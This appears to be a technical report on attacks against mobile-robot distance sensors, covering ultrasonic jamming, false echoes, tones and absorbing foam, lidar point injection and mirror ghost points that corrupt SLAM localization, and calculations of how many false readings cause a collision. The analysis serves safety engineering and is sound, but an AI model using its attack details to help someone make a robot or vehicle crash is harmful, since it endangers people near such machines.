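# Attacks on Robot Range Sensors: False Distance Readings, Unsafe Navigation and Safety Margins

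## How distance readings steer a mobile robot

A mobile robot, such as a hospital delivery cart or a patrol robot in an office corridor, avoids collisions largely by measuring distances. Its sensors send out sound or light and time the reflection. A range reading is the distance a sensor reports to the nearest object in one direction at one moment. The robot's computer turns these readings into motor commands many times a second. Someone nearby who can interfere with the sound or light can change how the robot moves without altering its software. The harm depends on how the sensor calculates distance and how the computer uses the result.

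### Timing an echo

Ultrasonic sensors use sound pitched too high for people to hear. Lidar uses laser light. Both usually work by time of flight: the sensor emits a short pulse, the pulse bounces off an object, and a clock measures the time *t* until the reflection returns. If the signal travels at speed *v*, the distance is

d = v × t / 2

with the division by two because the pulse covers the distance twice. For sound in air Gluck, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *Spoofing Attack on Ultrasonic Distance Sensors Using a Continuous Signal*, take *v* as 343 metres per second. A wall 2 m away then returns its echo after 4/343 of a second, or about 11.7 milliseconds. Light covers the same 4 m in about 13.3 nanoseconds. The clocks need very different precision as a result. An error of one microsecond shifts an ultrasound reading by less than a fifth of a millimetre and a lidar reading by 150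 m.

The sensor must also tell an echo from background sound. In the common ultrasonic design that Gluck and colleagues examined, the circuit amplifies the microphone's signal, filters out frequencies other than the sensor's own, amplifies the signal again, and passes it to a comparator, which counts it as an echo if it is stronger than a set level, called the echo threshold. If the threshold is too high, the sensor misses soft or distant objects, and if it is too low, stray noise registers as an object. The circuit checks only strength and frequency, so the sensor reports a distance for any sound that passes, whatever its source.

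The transmitter is still ringing right after the pulse, so the circuit ignores the microphone for a fixed time to keep the ringing from registering as an echo. This creates a blind zone in front of the sensor. Ignoring the first millisecond, for instance, hides everything closer than about 17 cm. The size of the zone varies a good deal. Gluck and colleagues give a working range of roughly 2 cm to 5 m for ultrasonic sensors in general, while *Neural Networks in Mobile Robot Motion* describes a laboratory robot whose rotating range finder measures distances only between 20 cm and 2.5 m.

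An ultrasonic pulse also spreads out in a cone, and the sensor reports the nearest sufficiently strong echo from anywhere inside it. With a cone 30 degrees wide, an object 2 m away could be anywhere across a span of about a metre. A lidar beam stays narrow, so a lidar can locate an object much more precisely, but it needs many beams to cover the same view. The wall-following robot in *Learning Fuzzy Controllers in Mobile Robotics with Embedded Preprocessing* (2014) carries two laser scanners that each sweep 180 degrees in half-degree steps, so neighbouring beams land less than 2 cm apart at 2 m. A ring of ultrasonic sensors spaced 15 degrees apart has its centre lines half a metre apart at that distance, and relies on the width of the cones to fill the gaps.

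### From a reading to the wheels

Software usually cleans the readings first. It may drop values outside the sensor's range, or take the median of the last three readings, which removes a single outlier but lets a false value through once it has lasted for two readings. It may also merge neighbouring sensors, for example by keeping only the smallest distance in each direction. Some robots then fit the readings to a map, while others decide directly from the readings. The decision sets the motors, the robot moves, and the sensors face a slightly different scene. This cycle is called a closed loop, and it means that a wrong decision alters every later reading.

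The simplest way to steer by distance readings is with a fixed distance rule. The robot in *Development of a Fuzzy-based Patrol Robot Using in Building Automation System* (2020) follows a wall on its left and aims to stay 30 cm from it. It drives straight if the left sensor reads 30 cm, turns right if the reading is smaller and turns left if it is larger. After each turn it drives 10 cm straight before taking a new reading, so one false reading commits it to a turn and another 10 cm of travel. The wall-following procedure in *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation* (2018) is slightly more complex, with a tolerance band around the preferred distance and separate behaviours for lining up with a wall and for making a wide turn. With rules like these, it is easy to work out how large an error must be to change what the robot does. If the patrol robot is 25 cm from the wall,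 a reading more than 5 cm too high makes it turn towards the wall instead of away.

A learned controller gets its behavior from examples rather than from a written rule that someone can read. Its designers show a model many readings, each paired with the right command, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match. In *Autonomous bot with ML-based reactive navigation for indoor environment* (2021), a classifier on a small onboard computer uses ultrasound readings to pick one of five outputs (front, back, left, right or stop), and a second board switches the two wheel motors to match. Millán, in *Robot Navigation*, gives the usual argument for learning, which is that outside simple tasks a human designer would have to anticipate every situation the robot might meet. Millán also credits neural networks, models built from layers of simple weighted sums, with robustness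 to noise. This is a fair argument when the errors are accidental, but a weaker one when an attacker causes them.

The third kind of decision-maker is a planner with a map. It needs localization, an estimate of the robot's own position, which often comes from shifting a lidar scan over the map until the two match. The planner then computes a route and steers the robot along it. A false reading can add an obstacle that does not exist or erase a real one. It can also corrupt the match, so that the robot steers as if it were somewhere else. Either error may outlast the false signal, because the robot keeps updating the same map and position estimate instead of starting afresh with each scan.

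A protective stop is a separate mechanism, ideally with its own sensor and wiring, that cuts the drive whenever anything comes closer than a set distance. It does not steer, and it overrides whatever rule, network or planner does. The "stop" output of the classifier above does not qualify, because it comes from the same model and readings that steer the robot. Even a true protective stop depends on a range reading, so if it shares a sensor with the controller, one false distance can cause errors in both.

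### The SCITOS G5 wall-following data

A small public dataset makes all this concrete. Researchers at the Federal University of Ceará in Brazil drove a SCITOS G5, a wheeled platform for research and industry, around a room and recorded what its sensors measured. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Wall-Following Robot Navigation Data* (2010), the robot followed the wall clockwise for four rounds with 24 ultrasound sensors in a ring around its "waist", 15 degrees apart. The recording has nine sets of readings per second and 5,456 sets in all, which comes to about ten minutes of driving. Each set carries one of four commands. A GitHub user, bugsNburgers, in *Wall-Following Robot Navigation Classification*, gives the count for each:

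| Command | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Move forward | 2,205 | 40.41% |
| Sharp right turn | 2,097 | 38.43% |
| Slight right turn | 826 | 15.13% |
| Slight left turn | 328 | 6.01% |

The mix of commands is lopsided because the robot goes clockwise around the inside of a room, keeping the wall on its left and turning right at the corners. This can make average accuracy misleading, since a model that never turned left could still score 94%. None of the commands is "stop". A controller trained on these data alone therefore outputs a movement for every input, even when a wall is a few centimetres ahead, so something else has to stop the robot.

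The commands came from a wall-following algorithm that steered the robot while the readings were collected, as Hammad, El-Sankary and Gu (2019) explain in *A Comparative Study on Machine Learning Algorithms*. The repository's description does not give the distances at which the algorithm switched commands, but its form can be partly inferred from the data. Besides the 24 raw readings, the dataset has "simplified distances", each the smallest reading within a 60-degree arc at the front, left, right or back. Hammad and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model that applies a series of yes-or-no threshold tests, on the front and left distances alone, and it predicted the command on held-out samples with 100% accuracy. So, at least on this drive, the original algorithm was equivalent to a few cut-offs on two distances. Because the algorithm generated the commands, a "correct" command in this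 dataset is one that agrees with the algorithm, and is not necessarily safe.

When a robot uses the smallest reading in an arc, one sensor reporting too short a distance is enough to lower the arc's value, but raising it requires every sensor in the arc that sees the near object to report too long a distance.

The task is harder for neural networks than for the tree. Freire, Barreto and colleagues, who created the problem, trained four kinds of network in a simulator and ran them on the real robot in *Short-term memory mechanisms in neural network learning of robot navigation tasks* (2009). Their results suggest that the task is not linearly separable, meaning that the readings can't be sorted correctly into commands using a single weighted sum per command. A perceptron, which computes only such sums, could not drive the robot around the room without collisions. A multilayer perceptron, which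 adds a layer of intermediate units, could, and so could the plain perceptron once it received past readings along with the current ones.

With all 24 readings as input, Hammad and colleagues measured 94.14% accuracy for a network with one hidden layer, 98.1% for their best deep network, and 99.82% for a method that combines many decision trees. At nine decisions a second, 94.14% accuracy means a wrong command about every two seconds on average, even without an attack. These accuracies may be too high, because the samples were randomly shuffled before being split into training and test sets. Readings taken a ninth of a second apart are nearly identical, so most test samples probably had a near-duplicate in the training set. Hammad and colleagues favour using all 24 sensors despite the lower scores, because a controller with only two inputs has little to fall back on if a sensor fails or gets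 noisy.

The dataset's labelling can mislead anyone who uses it to study attacks. The units column is blank, but the readings run from 0.34 to just over 5, which fits the five-metre reach of ordinary ultrasonic sensors, so metres is a safe guess. The class numbers are also unreliable. Freire, Veloso and Barreto's *wall-robot-navigation* (2015), as copied on the dataset-sharing site OpenML, numbers the commands in the order forward, slight right, sharp right, slight left. But the two-sensor version has 2,097 samples for class 2 and 328 for class 3, which the table above lists as the counts for sharp right and slight left.

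The third trap is more serious because it concerns which sensor faces forward. The repository lists US1 as the front sensor and US13 as the back one. If that were right, the front distance could never exceed the US1 reading, since it is the smallest value in an arc that includes US1. Yet in the statistics that bugsNburgers tabulates, US1 goes down to 0.400 while the front distance never falls below 0.495. The front minimum exactly matches that of US15, which is listed as near the back, and the back minimum of 0.367 exactly matches that of US23, which is listed as near the front. The most likely explanation is that the list has front and back reversed. A test that falsifies US1 to hide a wall ahead may therefore be falsifying a reading from behind the robot.

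### Noise and adversarial examples

Every range sensor is a little wrong even when nobody interferes. Sound travels at about 331 metres per second in air at 0 °C, so an ultrasonic sensor that assumes 343 will report a wall at 1 m as 1.035 m away. A smooth wall at a slant can reflect the pulse off to the side, and the sensor then reports a longer distance or none at all. Sensors on the same robot can also pick up each other's pulses. The SCITOS ring is probably prone to this. A pulse needs 29 milliseconds to reach 5 m and return, so firing the 24 sensors one after another and waiting that long after each pulse would take 0.7 seconds, but the recording has a complete set of readings every 0.11 seconds. Presumably several sensors fired at once, or some readings in each set were slightly old.

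An over-reading is a reported distance longer than the true one, and an under-reading is a shorter one. An over-reading ahead tends to keep the robot moving towards something it should avoid. An under-reading tends to make it brake or swerve unnecessarily, which is usually less harmful unless the swerve takes it into greater danger. A perturbation is any difference between the reading the controller receives and the one an undisturbed sensor would give. An attacker can cause one by spoofing, which makes the sensor accept a false signal as its own echo, or by jamming, which floods the sensor so that it cannot detect the true echo.

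A deliberate perturbation differs from noise because somebody chose it for its effect, and that choice can matter more than the perturbation's size. *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks against Deep Learning for Robot Navigation* (Ibn Khedher and Rezzoug, 2021) defines an adversarial example as an input with a minimal perturbation added to make the model decide wrongly. Researchers usually cap the change to each input at some value epsilon (ε), such as the perturbation of about 5% that a wall-following network reportedly tolerates.

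Errors chosen by an attacker can move a model's output much further than random errors of the same size. Suppose a model scores a command by adding up 24 readings, each multiplied by the same weight *w*. If every reading is off by ε in a random direction, most of the errors cancel, and the score typically moves by √24 × ε × w, or about 4.9 εw. An attacker who makes every error push the score the same way moves it by 24 εw, almost five times as far, even though each reading is still off by only ε. Real networks are more complicated than one sum, but the same effect occurs in them. The noise robustness that Millán credits to neural networks therefore gives limited protection against an attacker, because a network can tolerate years of random error and still have its decision flipped by a small, deliberate change to the readings.

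The calculation assumes that an attacker can set all 24 readings at will, which is easy in a data file but much harder in a room. Ibn Khedher and Rezzoug note that in real applications adversarial examples mostly come from changes to the environment. In *white box and black box adversarial attacks to obstacle avoidance* (2023), the attacker is another robot, which actively disturbs the sensor readings of a victim robot trying to reach a goal. Such an attacker can cause only false readings that are physically possible.

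## Listing the false readings an attacker can cause

The false readings an attacker can cause depend on where they stand, what they know about the sensor, whether their signal has a clear path to it, and how long they can keep up the attack. Methods range from applying a strip of tape to carefully timing a signal against one particular sensor.

### Position, knowledge, line of sight and time

Most studies assume an attacker who never touches the vehicle. Yan, Xu and Liu (2016), in *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*, attacked the parking sensors and radar of ordinary cars without touching them. Lim, Keoh and Thing (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Ultrasonic Sensor Vulnerability and Impact Assessment*, also let the attacker tamper with sensors on the outside of the vehicle, as long as the tampering is invisible to the naked eye. A delivery robot waiting unattended beside a lift could be tampered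 with in the same way. An attacker can also leave an object beside the robot's route and walk away. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *SoundFence*, also consider an attacker who sticks a small device to the target itself, so that the device moves with it.

Lou and colleagues rank attackers on ultrasonic sensors by how much they know. An attacker who knows nothing about the target can only flood it with false pulses, which produces short and slightly unsteady distances. One who has looked up or measured the sensor's pulse rhythm can hold a false distance steady, as long as attacker and sensor stay about the same distance apart. An attacker who has also observed the particular vehicle beforehand can do this while it drives along a simple path, such as a straight lane. To produce any sequence of distances in any setting, an attacker would have to track both the pulses and the vehicle in real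 time, and signal and computing delays would still rule out very short distances. Lou and colleagues analyzed the more capable attackers in theory and tested only the weaker ones.

Some of this knowledge is easy to get for mobile robots, because they tend to repeat their routes and anyone can buy a common sensor and study it at home. In *SoK*, a survey of hardware weaknesses in sensors, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note that most studies assume this kind of preparation, and that an attacker can often tell from the victim's behaviour whether the attack is working. They also warn that researchers tend to pick assumptions that favour the attack, which may exaggerate how practical it is.

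The attacker's signal has to arrive from an angle at which the sensor can receive it, but the attacker need not stand in the robot's path. In laboratory tests by Gluck and colleagues, a source outside the sensor's normal field of view, facing it at a 30-degree angle, still changed the reading. The SCITOS G5 wall-following robot has 24 sensors spaced 15 degrees apart, so a source straight ahead is within 30 degrees of four or five of them. The robot uses the smallest reading from those same sensors as its "front" distance, so an attacker must falsify all of them to hide a wall. A single source could do this if the laboratory result carries over to that robot.

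To fool software that takes the median of recent readings, an attacker has to sustain the error, because the median discards a single false reading. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars, rates the persistence needed as medium for a false lidar object that makes the car brake, and high for hiding a real object until the car hits it. The difference is plausible, since even a short gap in hiding the object gives the car a chance to detect it and stop.

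### Jamming an ultrasonic sensor

A jammed ultrasonic sensor usually reports a distance rather than an error, and its echo threshold determines which distance it reports.

Let *N* be the strength of the jamming noise at the sensor, *E* the strength of the true echo, and θ the threshold. Some sensors have a fixed θ. If *N* is greater than θ, the circuit registers an echo as soon as the blind period after the pulse ends. Calling that period t_b, the sensor reports

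d_min = v × t_b / 2

however far away the wall really is.

Other sensors measure the background noise and set θ above it so that ordinary noise doesn't register as an object. But jamming also raises θ, and once θ is greater than *E*, the sensor no longer detects the true echo. It waits until its time limit and reports either its maximum distance or no object.

Yan and colleagues jammed eight models of ultrasonic sensor in the laboratory, each with a real obstacle in front of it. Some models reported an obstacle within 10 cm, and the others detected nothing. They then jammed the sensors on four cars, and the obstacle disappeared from the parking system on all four. The slides of *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*, by Liu, Yan and Xu, list the cars as an Audi Q3, a Volkswagen Tiguan, a Ford Fiesta and a Tesla Model S.

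In the Tesla tests, jamming blinded the car's parking assistance from as far as 10 m away, but the source was at most 1 m away when the car parked itself and drove into the obstacle. Yan and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it suggests that the range at which an attack changes a display does not reliably predict the range at which it changes how the vehicle moves.

Adaptive thresholds help a sensor cope with everyday noise, but they can make it fail more dangerously under attack. When jammed, a robot with fixed thresholds will probably stop or turn away from an obstacle that isn't there, while one with adaptive thresholds may keep driving. The slides don't specify which a car should do.

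The SCITOS recording does not show which design its sensors use. If they adapt to noise, a jammed sensor would report a distance near 5 m, the maximum in the data. The recording contains many such values from open space, so an individual jammed reading would not be unusual input for a network trained on it.

### False echoes

An ultrasonic sensor takes the first strong enough sound after the blind period and ignores the rest of that cycle. If the true echo arrives at time *t* and a false one at an earlier time *t′*, the sensor reports

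d′ = v × t′ / 2

which is less than the true distance *d*. A false pulse that arrives after the true echo has no effect. The error d′ − d is therefore always negative, and it can't take the reading below the edge of the blind zone. For a wall 1 m away and a blind zone of 20 cm, a false echo can take up to 80 cm off the reading but cannot add anything to it.

To lengthen the reading, the attacker must also remove the true echo, using absorbing material or jamming. According to Lou and colleagues, a false pulse can then arrive at any moment up to the sensor's time limit, so the attacker can produce any distance up to the sensor's maximum. Yan and colleagues say that combining jamming with false echoes could lengthen or shorten a distance, but they report no test of this. Lou and colleagues credit Xu, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing and Enhancing the Security of Ultrasonic Sensors for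 Autonomous Vehicles*, with holding false readings steady in a laboratory by combining absorption with false echoes. Gluck and colleagues cite the same study for a jamming attack that made a Tesla Model S report its maximum distance.

False echoes are hard to time. Yan and colleagues estimate that a car's parking sensor can accept one during less than 12% of each cycle, and some cars vary the timing of their pulses, which makes prediction harder. A robot sensor with a longer range waits longer for its echo, so a false echo is somewhat easier to time when nothing is nearby. On the cars, Yan and colleagues mostly produced readings that jumped about at random, though some settings made the distance swing between near and far or hover around one value. They also made obstacles appear on the display when nothing was in range.

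Lou and colleagues got steadier results. All three sensor models they bought accepted false echoes from another sensor of the same model. They then fixed a sensor and an attacking device to one suitcase and walked it along outdoors. Bumps in the road spoiled some of the false echoes, but the sensor still reported most of the chosen distances. They did not try this on a real vehicle, partly for safety reasons. The suitcase test resembles an attack from a device stuck to a slow robot, because the distance between attacker and sensor hardly changes. It is much weaker evidence about a stationary attacker and a robot driving past.

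### Steady tones

Gluck and colleagues avoided the timing problem by using a continuous tone. They traced the signal through the sensor's circuit and found nothing odd in the microphone's output, but the first amplifier produced a short spike some time after each of the sensor's own pulses. The circuit registered this spike as an echo. A stronger tone made the spike come earlier, which shortened the reported distance. They tentatively suggest that sending a pulse briefly lowers the voltage in the receiving circuit and the tone changes how quickly the circuit recovers.

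With an object 1.7 m away, the reported distance fell almost linearly as the tone got stronger. With nothing in range, the sensor still reported an object, in one recording at 55 cm. The attack worked on 10 of the 11 sensor models tested. It gave wide and consistent control over the distance on six of them, while the other four responded inconsistently, only over a narrow range, or both. Settings that worked on one sensor also worked on eight others of the same model, so an attacker could buy the same model and practise on it.

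Ten of the 11 sensor models were vulnerable, but most were cheap modules for electronics projects, so this fraction does not estimate the share of all robots at risk. The one model that resisted also shows that the weakness comes from particular circuits rather than from ultrasonic ranging itself.

Gluck and colleagues also tested a commercial drone, which measures its height with an ultrasonic sensor on its underside. When the tone began, the measured height fell below the true height, and the hovering drone climbed until the reading returned to its earlier value. In a second test, the pilot told the drone to descend, and it stopped too high. The attack worked from as far as nine metres away.

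To choose a particular false distance, the attacker has to know how far away the sensor is, because the tone weakens as it spreads. This is harder when the robot is moving, but the movement can also help the attacker. As the robot drives towards a fixed source, the tone gets stronger and the false distance shrinks faster than the robot is moving, so an object appears to be rushing towards it. A check that only looks for sudden jumps may miss this, because the false distance can change gradually.

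### Covered sensors and soft surfaces

The simplest attacks stop the echo from reaching the receiver. Lim and colleagues put clear tape over an ultrasonic sensor's transmitter, its receiver, or both, and placed a small piece of cardboard 10, 20 or 30 cm away. In all nine combinations, the sensor reported that nothing was in range.

They also wrapped objects in acoustic foam, which absorbs sound:

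| Object | Reading at 10 cm | Reading at 20 cm | Reading at 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foam alone | 37 cm | 37 cm | 37 cm |
| Bottle in foam | 69 cm or out of range | 91 cm or out of range | Out of range |
| Drink can in foam | 70 cm or out of range | Out of range | Out of range |

The sensor gave a constant reading of 37 cm for the foam alone. The test track ended at about 35 cm, so the sensor probably failed to detect the foam and measured whatever stood behind it. If so, a robot approaching a foam-covered post in front of a wall would get a believable distance to the wall rather than to the post.

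Yan and colleagues report that foam also hid objects and people from the parking sensors of cars. The effect depends on both the material and the sensor. A blanket about 20 cm away absorbed the pulses of two of the sensor models that Lou and colleagues tried, but a third, weatherproof model still detected a reflection. The attacker needs no knowledge of timing, and the error lasts until somebody removes the cover.

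In theory, an attacker could also cancel the echo with a second sound wave, the way noise-cancelling headphones work. Yan and colleagues report only preliminary experiments with this method. Gluck and colleagues consider it very difficult in practice, because the cancellation would fail if the attacker, sensor or object moved a few millimetres.

Two ordinary sensors can disturb each other without an attacker. Lim and colleagues pointed two at each other from 30 cm apart. One gave readings between 4 and 29 cm and the other between 1 and 26 cm, though at times they settled at 14 to 17 cm and 12 to 16 cm, respectively. These steadier readings are close to half the true distance, probably because sound from the other sensor crosses the gap only once, while the distance formula assumes a round trip. If both sensors fire together, each therefore reports about half the gap. Two similar robots meeting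 in a corridor could cause under-readings in each other this way, and an attacker could produce the same effect by bringing another robot.

### Lidar: points added, removed and reflected

A lidar scan is a set of points, often called a point cloud, each with a direction and a distance. An attacker can add points, remove them, or make the lidar's own light take a longer path.

An attacker can add a false point by sending the lidar a light pulse that the sensor registers as a reflection of its own. The timing of the pulse sets the point's distance. Its direction depends on where the lidar is pointing when the pulse arrives, so drawing a particular shape requires knowing how that lidar model scans. False points can form a whole wall. They can also replace true points, making the measured distance too short or too long.

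Yan and colleagues report that Petit and others had already blinded, jammed and spoofed a lidar before Yan's team studied cars. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) reviews the later work. Early attacks on localization stayed in laboratories or used lidars that scan a single flat plane. By 2024, researchers had shown they could replace nearly all the points across 80 degrees of a lidar's view. That would be about 160 beams on the half-degree scanners of one of the earlier wall-following robots.

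Removal attacks use laser light to suppress the true returns, causing an over-reading or a gap where an object should be. Physical objects can have a similar effect. *MirrorDrift* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which reflective sheets removed the points from a patch of ground. The gap resembled a shadow, and the car's software treated it as an object. Missing distances led to a false obstacle in this case, so the direction of an error in the readings does not always predict the software's mistake.

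An attacker can also cause false readings with a mirror, without using a laser. Suppose a beam travels 2 m to a mirror, bounces off, and travels another 3 m to a wall. The light comes back the same way, and the lidar reports a point 5 m away in the direction of the mirror, where there is nothing. Engineers call this a ghost point. The nearest object in that direction is the mirror, at 2 m, so the reading is 3 m too long. The mirror also hides whatever is behind it. A mirror 1 m wide, facing the lidar from 2 m away, fills about 28 degrees of the view, or about 56 beams spaced half a degree apart.

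Newer lidars have ways to reject light from other sources, but these do not help against reflections of the lidar's own light. Nagata and colleagues tested four lidar models indoors and found ghost points on all four, including the three that had some protection against interference.

### From false points to a false position

False points do more lasting damage when a robot uses lidar to work out where it is. The programs in both 2026 studies do SLAM, short for simultaneous localization and mapping, which means building a map while estimating the robot's position in it. They compare each scan with earlier ones. The program pairs nearby points and looks for the movement that brings the pairs closest together. For a robot that only slides without turning, the best movement *m* in the simplest version minimizes

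Σ |p_i + m − q_i|²

where p_i is a point in the new scan and q_i is its partner in the old one. The answer is the average of the differences q_i − p_i. If a fraction *f* of the pairs are false and they all suggest an extra movement δ, the estimate is off by f × δ. Suppose a fifth of the pairs are false and each suggests an extra 10 cm to the left. The estimate then shifts 2 cm to the left per scan, or 20 cm a second at ten scans a second. Real programs give less weight to pairs that fit badly and ignore those that lie too far apart, so they resist better than this. But they can't ignore false points that look like normal movement.

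Earlier attacks on localization worked mainly in places with few features, because in a room full of corners and furniture the true pairs outweigh the false ones. These attacks added a curved wall at a fixed distance, whose errors pointed in several directions and partly cancelled. D-SLAMSpoof (Nagata and colleagues, March 2026) was designed for places with many features. It adds a flat or corner-shaped wall, whose errors all point the same way, and varies its distance. An attacker who chooses the errors in 24 ultrasound readings so that they add up is using the same principle.

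They first tested the attack in simulation by adding false points to recorded scans from a university campus. They tried 100 attacker positions on each of three courses, with three SLAM programs, and counted an attack as successful if the position error reached 3 m. The curved wall succeeded in 22.8% of cases on average, and the new method in 87.2%.

Nagata and colleagues then recorded real sensor data indoors while a laser added the points. The same three programs were off by 3 m or more in nearly 100% of runs. Each set of 100 runs repeats the calculation on the same recording with different random starting values, so the programs fail reliably on those recordings, but this doesn't show that nearly all of 100 separate attacks would succeed. They expect the method to work less well on newer lidars that vary their timing or mark their pulses. They also propose a defence that compares the lidar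 position with readings from motion sensors.

MirrorDrift, also from March 2026, gets past such protected lidars with a large mirror beside the route. The attacker turns the mirror slowly back and forth so that the ghost points move from scan to scan. The attacker has to know the route but not the lidar model or the software. Delivery robots on fixed routes suit this attack well, and Nagata and colleagues name transport robots as an example.

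In simulation, the average position error was 6 to 21 cm without a mirror and 43 to 55 cm with a randomly placed one. Careful placement raised it to between 2.29 and 3.31 m, depending on the program. In a test that separated the mirror's two effects, the error stayed under 25 cm when the mirror only blocked the view and exceeded 2 m when it only added ghost points. The attack weakened with distance, and careful placement helped little once the mirror was more than about 3 m from the robot's path.

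For the outdoor test, Nagata and colleagues mounted a lidar with built-in interference protection on an electric wheelchair. The position errors for the three programs were 3.46, 4.77 and 6.03 m. Each is a root-mean-square error, a kind of average over the course that gives large errors extra weight. All three results come from one place. The researchers measured only the estimated position and did not let a robot steer by it, so the experiment does not show how soon a robot would have hit something or stopped.

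A robot like the SCITOS wall follower, which decides directly from its current readings, has no position estimate to corrupt. An attacker can still give it false distances, but only while the attack lasts. A hospital cart that uses a map could still have the wrong position estimate after it has passed the mirror.

### Radar and depth cameras

Radar measures distance with radio waves and is open to the same two basic attacks, jamming and false signals. Yan and colleagues parked a Tesla Model S in front of a cart of equipment, which the car displayed as another vehicle. When they jammed the radar, the vehicle disappeared from the display until the jamming stopped. When they sent false radar signals, the displayed distance changed periodically. They found the signal settings for this second attack partly by luck, and the car was stationary during the test.

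Some depth cameras calculate distance from the difference between two cameras' views of the same scene. *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering* (2024) points out that an attacker could falsify the distances by deliberately misaligning the two cameras. The attacker would have to touch the robot, and the error would last until somebody recalibrated the cameras.

The same work describes a person who held up cardboard in front of a cleaning robot. The robot mistook the cardboard for a permanent wall and reported that it had finished a smaller room than the real one. Its readings were correct, because the cardboard was really there, so a list of false readings will miss tricks of this kind.

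### The errors side by side

In the table, "over" and "under" mean over-readings and under-readings. Few of the experiments measured how many sensors an attack reaches, so those entries are partly inferred from geometry. Few of the errors are as small as a few percent of the true distance. An attacker can cause a small error, for example with a weak tone, but has no reason to keep it small.

| Sensor and attack | Error | Size | Sensors or beams affected | Duration | Knowledge needed | Where shown |
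|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound: jamming, fixed threshold | Under | Reading drops to under 10 cm | Those facing the source | While the noise lasts | Type of sensor | Yan and colleagues: laboratory |
| Ultrasound: jamming, adaptive threshold | Over | Reading rises to the maximum | Those facing the source | While the noise lasts | Type of sensor | Yan and colleagues: laboratory and four cars |
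| Ultrasound: false echo | Under | Anything from the blind zone to the true distance | One or a few neighbours | One cycle per false echo | None for unsteady readings, pulse rhythm for steady ones | Yan and colleagues: cars; Lou and colleagues: laboratory and a suitcase at walking pace |
| Ultrasound: false echo with the true one hidden | Over or under | Up to the maximum range | Those facing both the source and the hidden object | While both continue | Pulse rhythm for steady readings | Lou and colleagues: laboratory |
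| Ultrasound: steady tone | Under | From slight to more than a metre | Those within the receiving angle | While the tone lasts | Distance to the sensor, to choose the reading | Gluck and colleagues: laboratory and a flying drone |
| Ultrasound: covered sensor | Over | No object reported | The covered sensor | Until someone removes the cover | None | Lim and colleagues: laboratory |
| Ultrasound: absorbing surface | Over | 10 to 20 cm read as 69 to 91 cm, or as nothing | All that face the object | While the material stays | None | Lim and colleagues: laboratory; Yan and colleagues: parking sensors |
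| Ultrasound: facing sensor | Under, unsteady | Often about half the distance | Those facing each other | While both operate | None | Lim and colleagues: laboratory |
| Lidar: added points | Over or under | False wall at 1 to 50 m; position error of 3 m or more | Up to 80 degrees of view | While the laser follows the lidar | Route and scan pattern | Nagata and colleagues: simulation and indoor recordings |
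| Lidar: removed points | Over, or a gap | Object disappears | Up to 80 degrees of view | While the laser follows the lidar | Details of the lidar | Earlier work that Nagata and colleagues review |
| Lidar: mirror | Over | Extra path beyond the mirror; position error of 3.46 to 6.03 m | Beams that hit the mirror | While the robot passes, though the position error can remain | Route | Nagata and colleagues: simulation and a wheelchair outdoors |
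| Radar: jamming | Over, or no object | Object disappears | The whole radar | While the signal lasts | Radar's working band | Yan and colleagues: parked car |
| Depth camera: misaligned lenses | Over or under | Not measured | The whole image | Until recalibration | Access to the camera | Proposed, not tested |

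## Tracing false readings to unsafe decisions

A false reading does harm only if it changes how the robot moves. The reading first passes through a filter, sometimes a map, and then the rule, network or planner that picks the next command. Any of these steps can discard it, depending mostly on how plausible the error looks and how long it lasts.

Two surveys, both with titles beginning "SoK" (systematization of knowledge), trace these routes through robots and self-driving cars. In the earlier one, Xu, Han and colleagues sorted the attacks in 71 papers into seven routes. A false signal corrupts either the robot's estimate of its own state, such as its position, or its picture of the surroundings. The error then disturbs the motors directly, changes the robot's next decision, or changes its whole path. On two of the routes, the first error changes what the sensors pick up next, and that change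 causes the damage. Xu, Han and colleagues listed 103 possible attacks of this kind, and earlier researchers had demonstrated 26 of them.

The 2025 *SoK*, by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, covers 121 papers and represents each attack as a chain of errors, with a condition for each error to lead to the next. For example, a false car in a lidar scan leads to hard braking only if the victim vehicle is moving, it gives the lidar more weight than the other sensors, and the false car appears close to it. The chains are based on expert judgement rather than measurement. Fifteen researchers who reviewed the chains mostly found them correct, but only 53% approved of how the chains handle uncertainty.

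Neither survey covers controllers in which a single network turns readings directly into commands. The SCITOS wall follower works this way when a network steers it. An error passes through fewer stages in such a robot, which has no map or object tracker to reject it.

### Collision after an over-reading

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 0.5 m/s, takes nine readings a second, and stops for good at the first reading of 50 cm or less. It moves about 5.6 cm between readings. With true readings, it comes to rest about 40 cm from the wall if it rolls another 10 cm after the stop command.

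Now an attacker makes the first *n* readings inside the 50 cm zone too long. The stop command comes *n* readings late, when the distance to the wall is

50 − 5.6 × n cm

and the robot hits the wall if this is less than 10 cm. Seven false readings leave a gap of about a centimetre, and eight cause contact. The whole attack lasts 0.9 seconds. Other thresholds give other counts:

| Robot stops at | False readings in a row that cause contact | Duration |
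|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 2 | 0.2 s |
| 30 cm | 4 | 0.4 s |
| 50 cm | 8 | 0.9 s |
| 100 cm | 17 | 1.9 s |

The counts assume that one reading falls exactly at the threshold. If the first reading inside the zone comes a little later, one fewer may be enough.

All eight false readings must be consecutive, because a single true one stops this robot. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all eight succeed in 0.9⁸, or 43%, of approaches. At 50% per reading, all eight succeed in only 0.4%. Real failures probably come in clusters, so these figures are rough. Zhang and colleagues rate an error as highly continuous only if the attack works in at least 90% of frames, but an attack that just met this threshold would still fail in more than half of approaches here. A strip of tape over the sensor, by contrast, affects every reading.

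A median filter doesn't help against an error this long. Taking the median of the last three readings delays the false value by one reading, but also keeps it in the output for one reading after the attack ends. The filter delays the true distances too, so in the 50 cm example seven false readings are enough instead of eight.

A planner with a map has some protection because it can keep an obstacle on the map after detecting it. It loses that protection if it takes a long reading to mean that the space in front is empty and erases the obstacle. A network trained on the SCITOS data cannot stop, so it has to turn in time to avoid obstacles, and false distances ahead can delay the turn just as they delay a stop.

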